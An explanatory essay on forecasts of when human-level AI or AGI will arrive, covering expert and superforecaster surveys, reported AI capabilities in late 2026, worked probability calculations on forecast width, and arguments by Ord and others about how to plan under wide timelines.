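Superforecasters have also given answers that are hard to reconcile. In the 2022 tournament, their median forecast was 2060 for a system that passes four tests, one of which is a two-hour conversation with judges trying to unmask it. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AGI, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. The second event is harder, so these answers don't strictly conflict. But about 26% of superforecasters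 gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a gap too large for the two extra years to explain.

The 2050 figure from the 2026 panel needs careful reading for the same reason. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

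Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. They put the overall median in the late 2050s, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panelists said. The question is also about what panelists will say, which might lag behind the technology or run ahead of it. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute had previously reported the panel's guesses about how other panelists would vote as ordinary probabilities, and changed the wording after readers objected.

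### What AI can do in late 2026

The clearest advance is in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Several independent checkers confirmed every step the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

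This was Armstrong and Sotala's own example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and it came only 14 years after they had suggested that no solution was close. That is a good argument for wide error bars. The forecasts for mathematics that researchers gave in a 2016 survey also look far too late now. They gave AI even odds of winning the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, by 2051, and of generating and proving top theorems by 2066. The Riemann proof does not strictly meet the second description, since Riemann supplied the conjecture and a mathematician steered the work, but it still makes both dates very hard to believe.

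AI has also improved quickly at software tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take human experts. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the 2026 panel survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

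Results on office-style work are more mixed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Such a large difference between set-ups is a reason not to read too much into any single score.

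### Has it already arrived?

Some people in the industry think AGI already exists. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to "the AGI era", and said of AGI in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition or named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The group behind ARC-AGI-3 cautions that even a perfect score on it would not prove AGI.

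Others disagreed at once. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called Astra "proto-AGI", arguing that the public evidence did not show it outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributed part of the confusion to the term "AGI", whose meaning has shifted since it spread beyond the technical literature. If human-level AI means matching people across most mental work, the scores above support the claim for mathematics and much of programming, but not yet for ordinary computer tasks. Machines that can do every task, including physical ones, are further off.

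The dispute affects Muehlhauser's two bounds differently. In 2013 he warned against being confident that human-level AI was more than a century away, and that warning hardly needs defending now. Anyone who is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive after 2113 has to explain why systems that already help prove the Riemann hypothesis would fall short of people for another 87 years.

Whether the warning against confidence in a date before 2043 still holds depends on the definition. By Brockman's definition, the event has already happened, although that doesn't mean anyone should have been sure of it in 2013. By LEAP's definition, the warning holds easily, since the median expert gave only about a 20% chance by 2039, though the panel answered before Astra and the autumn's proofs. If the definition is AI that can do most mental work, being 90% sure is easier to defend than it was in 2013, because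 17 more years is a long time at the recent pace. But AI still scores poorly on routine computer work, and progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, which are both reasons to stay below 90%.

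## How wide a forecast should be, and what follows for planning

A poor forecasting record is a reason to change the next forecast, but not always to widen it. Suppose ten past forecasts each named a date exactly ten years too early. The next forecaster should add ten years to the date, and can then keep the range quite narrow. If instead five forecasts were ten years too early and five were ten years too late, shifting the date would not help, and the next forecaster should allow ten years on each side.

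The old predictions of human-level AI can't show which remedy applies, because a prediction that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. Forecasts of nearer milestones can already be checked for errors in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that nearly everybody had expected slower progress. Superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts did better, and Todd's own numbers were too low as well. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and not by much. When they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

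Taken alone, that is an argument for earlier dates rather than wider ranges. But the famous predictions of the 1960s were far too early, and anyone who responded by adding years to every later AI forecast would have been even further off on the mathematics Olympiad. The better argument for wide ranges is that nobody knows whether forecasts for the next decade will be too early or too late, so they have to allow for error in both directions.

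### Individual forecasts and the aggregate

The disagreement that Armstrong and Sotala found counts against individual forecasts, but AI Impacts denied that it makes "the aggregate distribution" uninformative. If a hundred people each name a different year between 2027 and 2126, at most one of them is right. But if AI is equally likely to arrive in any of those years, their answers taken together match the true probabilities exactly. Disagreement is therefore a reason for each person to widen their range to about the width of the group's, but not beyond it.

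Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, made the same case for surveys. Grace thought the answers were very likely inaccurate and biased, but would have to be extremely bad to be worth ignoring, because there was so little other evidence. In the surveys that asked for probabilities, the 10% year always fell in the 2020s, and the 50% year almost always fell between 2040 and 2050. Grace suspected that respondents agreed mostly because people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions.

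Errors that everybody shares limit this argument. Muehlhauser (2015) suggested one in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* People with no idea when a technology will come may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. He also noticed that hardware extrapolations agreed closely with expert opinion, but the best-known extrapolations were famous enough to have influenced the experts. An aggregate forecast should therefore be somewhat wider to allow for shared errors, though the surveys can't show how much wider.

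### Muehlhauser's 10 to 120 years

Muehlhauser wrote that report for Open Philanthropy two years after his MIRI post. His answer to the title's question was "Very little". His own 70% interval for the wait was roughly 10 to 120 years, and he called it "unstable and uncertain". He was forecasting a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, even if it cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

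An interval doesn't give the odds for dates inside or outside it unless one assumes a shape. A log-normal distribution is convenient: the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so half the median wait is as far from the middle as twice the median. Muehlhauser specified no shape, and the choice here is only for illustration. The median wait is then √(10 × 120), or about 35 years, which gives 2050. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(120/10) ÷ (2 × 1.036), or about 1.20, because the 85th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.036 standard deviations above its middle. The other probabilities follow:

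| Arrival, counted from October 2015 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 15% |
| Within 20 years | 32% |
| Within 35 years | 50% |
| After more than 100 years | 19% |

Even a forecast with an interval this wide can turn out wrong. Muehlhauser said he was confident there would be no such machine within ten years, partly because he could list so many things that AI systems still lacked. The ten years ended in October 2025, and by his definition he was right. His interval also implies an 81% chance of arrival within a century, which would have surprised many people in 2015.

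By "unstable" he meant that if he forgot his answer and were asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years instead. The same calculation then gives a median wait of 37 years, which is almost unchanged. But the chance of arrival within ten years falls from 15% to 7%, and the chance of a wait of more than a century falls from 19% to 12%. The tails are the least stable part of a wide forecast, which makes it harder to plan for an early arrival.

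The example also shows how the passage of time alone should change a forecast. Eleven years without arrival rule out the 17% of the probability that lay before late 2026, and scaling up the rest moves the median to about 2060. The median wait was 35 years in 2015 and is 34 now, and it never fell below 32 in between. Someone who held this forecast and learned nothing else would have kept saying "about 35 years" for a decade. Muehlhauser had noticed that the median prediction seemed to recede by about a year every year, and updating in this way can produce that pattern without any bias.

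Actual forecasts moved earlier instead, so evidence must have moved them, though it didn't need to be overwhelming. In the example, the chance of arrival by 2038 is a bit less than one in four after eleven years of waiting. Raising that to even odds takes evidence that is three to four times as likely to appear if AI is coming by 2038 as if it isn't. A wide forecast can therefore shift by decades on fairly ordinary evidence, and a large shift doesn't by itself suggest that the earlier forecast was foolish.

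### Ord's case for broad timelines

The fullest recent argument for wide forecasts is *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, published by Forethought. Ord argues that because experts disagree, each should allow that one of the others may be right. Someone with a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, but when two such people disagree, each has the clearer view half the time.

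Ord's other reason is that even forecasters who seem to be on opposite sides have broad distributions. He compares three forecasts from 2023, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a reasonable choice would be a mixture of the three, which averages the probabilities they give to each year. If one person gives a 90% chance by some date and another gives 10%, the mixture gives 50%, and it spans the range of dates over which they disagree.

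Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away, or about 2029 to 2126. That interval is close to the one Armstrong gave after his talk in 2012, although Ord's median is only 12 years away.

The argument from disagreement is weaker when the experts are not equals or are not forecasting the same event. A researcher who can watch AI speed up work inside a company knows something that an outsider doesn't, and giving both views equal weight ignores that knowledge. On Ord's argument, ranges can also shrink if the experts converge. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution had moved later since 2023 and Erdil's had moved earlier.

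### From a distribution to a headline

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the main author of *AI 2027*, and people usually count him among those who expect AI soon. His forecasts for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks have gone like this:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | Median 2028 |
| Early 2026, as given by Ord | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
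| August 2026 | Median November 2028; 23% by the end of 2027 |
| November 2026, with his co-authors | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The August figures come from readers' comments on the AI Futures Project's site. The last two rows assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so their dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast for a lesser milestone earlier in the spring. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

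The November change followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They now all expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones. As recently as January, Lifland's median for expert-level AI was 2035.

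Events with a 4% chance do happen, and METR's estimate is imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Still, people who think hard about uncertainty, and publish their full range of it, gave too little probability to an outcome less than three months away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

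Most readers never see any of this, because news reports tend to give one date. *AI 2027* was the worst affected. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing, but by publication it was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year in the title was closer to the authors' modes, or single most likely years. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its mode comes well before its median. In the Muehlhauser example, the mode is around the start of 2024, with only a 12% chance of arrival by then. Ord complains that many outlets presented an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction, and he expects people to call the whole field discredited if 2027 passes without the events it describes.

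Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, tried to correct such reports in January, with little effect. In October, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034, although his latest figure was November 2028. Five weeks later, Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, appeared under a headline in which experts say that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That wording would be true whether the chance was 5% or 60%, but someone who read only the headlines would think the experts had moved the date by seven years in little more than a month.

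One of Ord's readers suggested quoting the years by which AI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, much as American colleges publish the range of their students' test scores. The blogger Scott Alexander already does this in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which gives 2027, 2034 and 2045 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He leaves the remaining 25% partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and surveys don't allow for that kind of shared error.

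### People who accept narrower ranges

Some people think such wide ranges are unjustified. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. He based these forecasts on AI's steady improvement as companies trained larger models and found better methods.

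In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted sharper definitions and predictions for the intermediate steps, and thought early 2027 unlikely. Critics count Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 as a miss. But in Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too fast, and METR's estimate makes 2027 look much less odd than it did. Amodei's "almost certainly" is harder to accept, because it has to cover delays unrelated to how fast the technology can move, such as a war over chip supplies or an agreed pause. The AI Futures Project leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts, and Amodei's date would be easier to defend if he did the same.

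On the late side, some sceptics call AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely, and in 2025 one put the chance at well under 0.1%. They argue that large language models generalise poorly, that something new will have to replace them, and that new ideas in AI take decades to mature. For example, 41 years passed between an early form of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and the image-recognition system that made the method famous. Many researchers share the first premise. Voss cites a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers in which 76% thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

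These are fair reasons for a median well after 2032, but not for a probability as low as 0.1%. For that, the sceptic would have to be at least 99.9% sure that current methods won't be enough, and nearly certain that no replacement will arrive in time. About a quarter of the surveyed researchers would not call it unlikely that current methods will be enough. One critic, who also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, answered that the replacement may have existed for years in papers nobody reads, and that the time from first impressive results to AGI could be short. This critic would not have objected to "less than 20%". The sceptic conceded that nobody knows which idea will work, or therefore how long it would take, which is hard to reconcile with odds of a thousand to one.

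### Planning with a wide forecast

Ord warns against two misuses of uncertainty that he thinks are common in policy. One is to pick a favourite date from the credible range and act as if it were settled. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

If planners wait until the experts agree, they will probably still be waiting when the event being forecast happens, and by then only crude responses will be left. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) cites the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. A scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years. Cotra doesn't think this is a defect, since people with different starting views can agree only because the rules of evidence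 are strict. But those rules work too slowly for action on AI to depend on them.

Ord recommends a spread of work that covers both early and late arrival. Governments, academics and civil society should do more about the chance that AI comes soon, when we would be least prepared. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety focus too much on early arrival, and may be betting on it rather than just insuring against it. If AI comes in 2035, other politicians will be in office, other companies may lead, and China may make its own advanced chips. Plans tailored to 2026 would fit that world badly, but slow projects such as training students or founding a research field would have had time to produce results.

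Ord's example is a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving first, which reduces the book's expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. If the chance of being too late is *p*, a slow project is better than a quick one when its full value is more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as great. That threshold is 1.25 times when *p* is 20%, and twice when *p* is 50%. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many slow projects would still be the better choice at either probability.

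In the most substantial reply to the essay, the author accepts the broad distribution but still concludes that most people should focus on early arrival. The author put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The argument depends less on those odds than on where effort matters most. Early arrival is more dangerous, fewer people are prepared for it, and it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work that needs ten years is also of little use if AI comes in three, whereas work aimed at early arrival tends to stay useful even if AI comes late.

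Ord partly agrees. He counts the present neglect of safety work as a further reason to do it now, sometimes a bigger one than the risk of finishing too late. People still disagree about how much more a year of work is worth if AI comes early, and this can't be worked out from a timeline forecast. Another reader doubted that the field is protected against early arrival even now, because so few people work on slowing AI down, which may be the only thing that helps if there is no time to solve the technical problems.

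After the November forecasts, Mowshowitz argued that a plan is bad if it assumes nothing decisive can happen in 2027 or has no fallback in case 2027 is an ordinary year.
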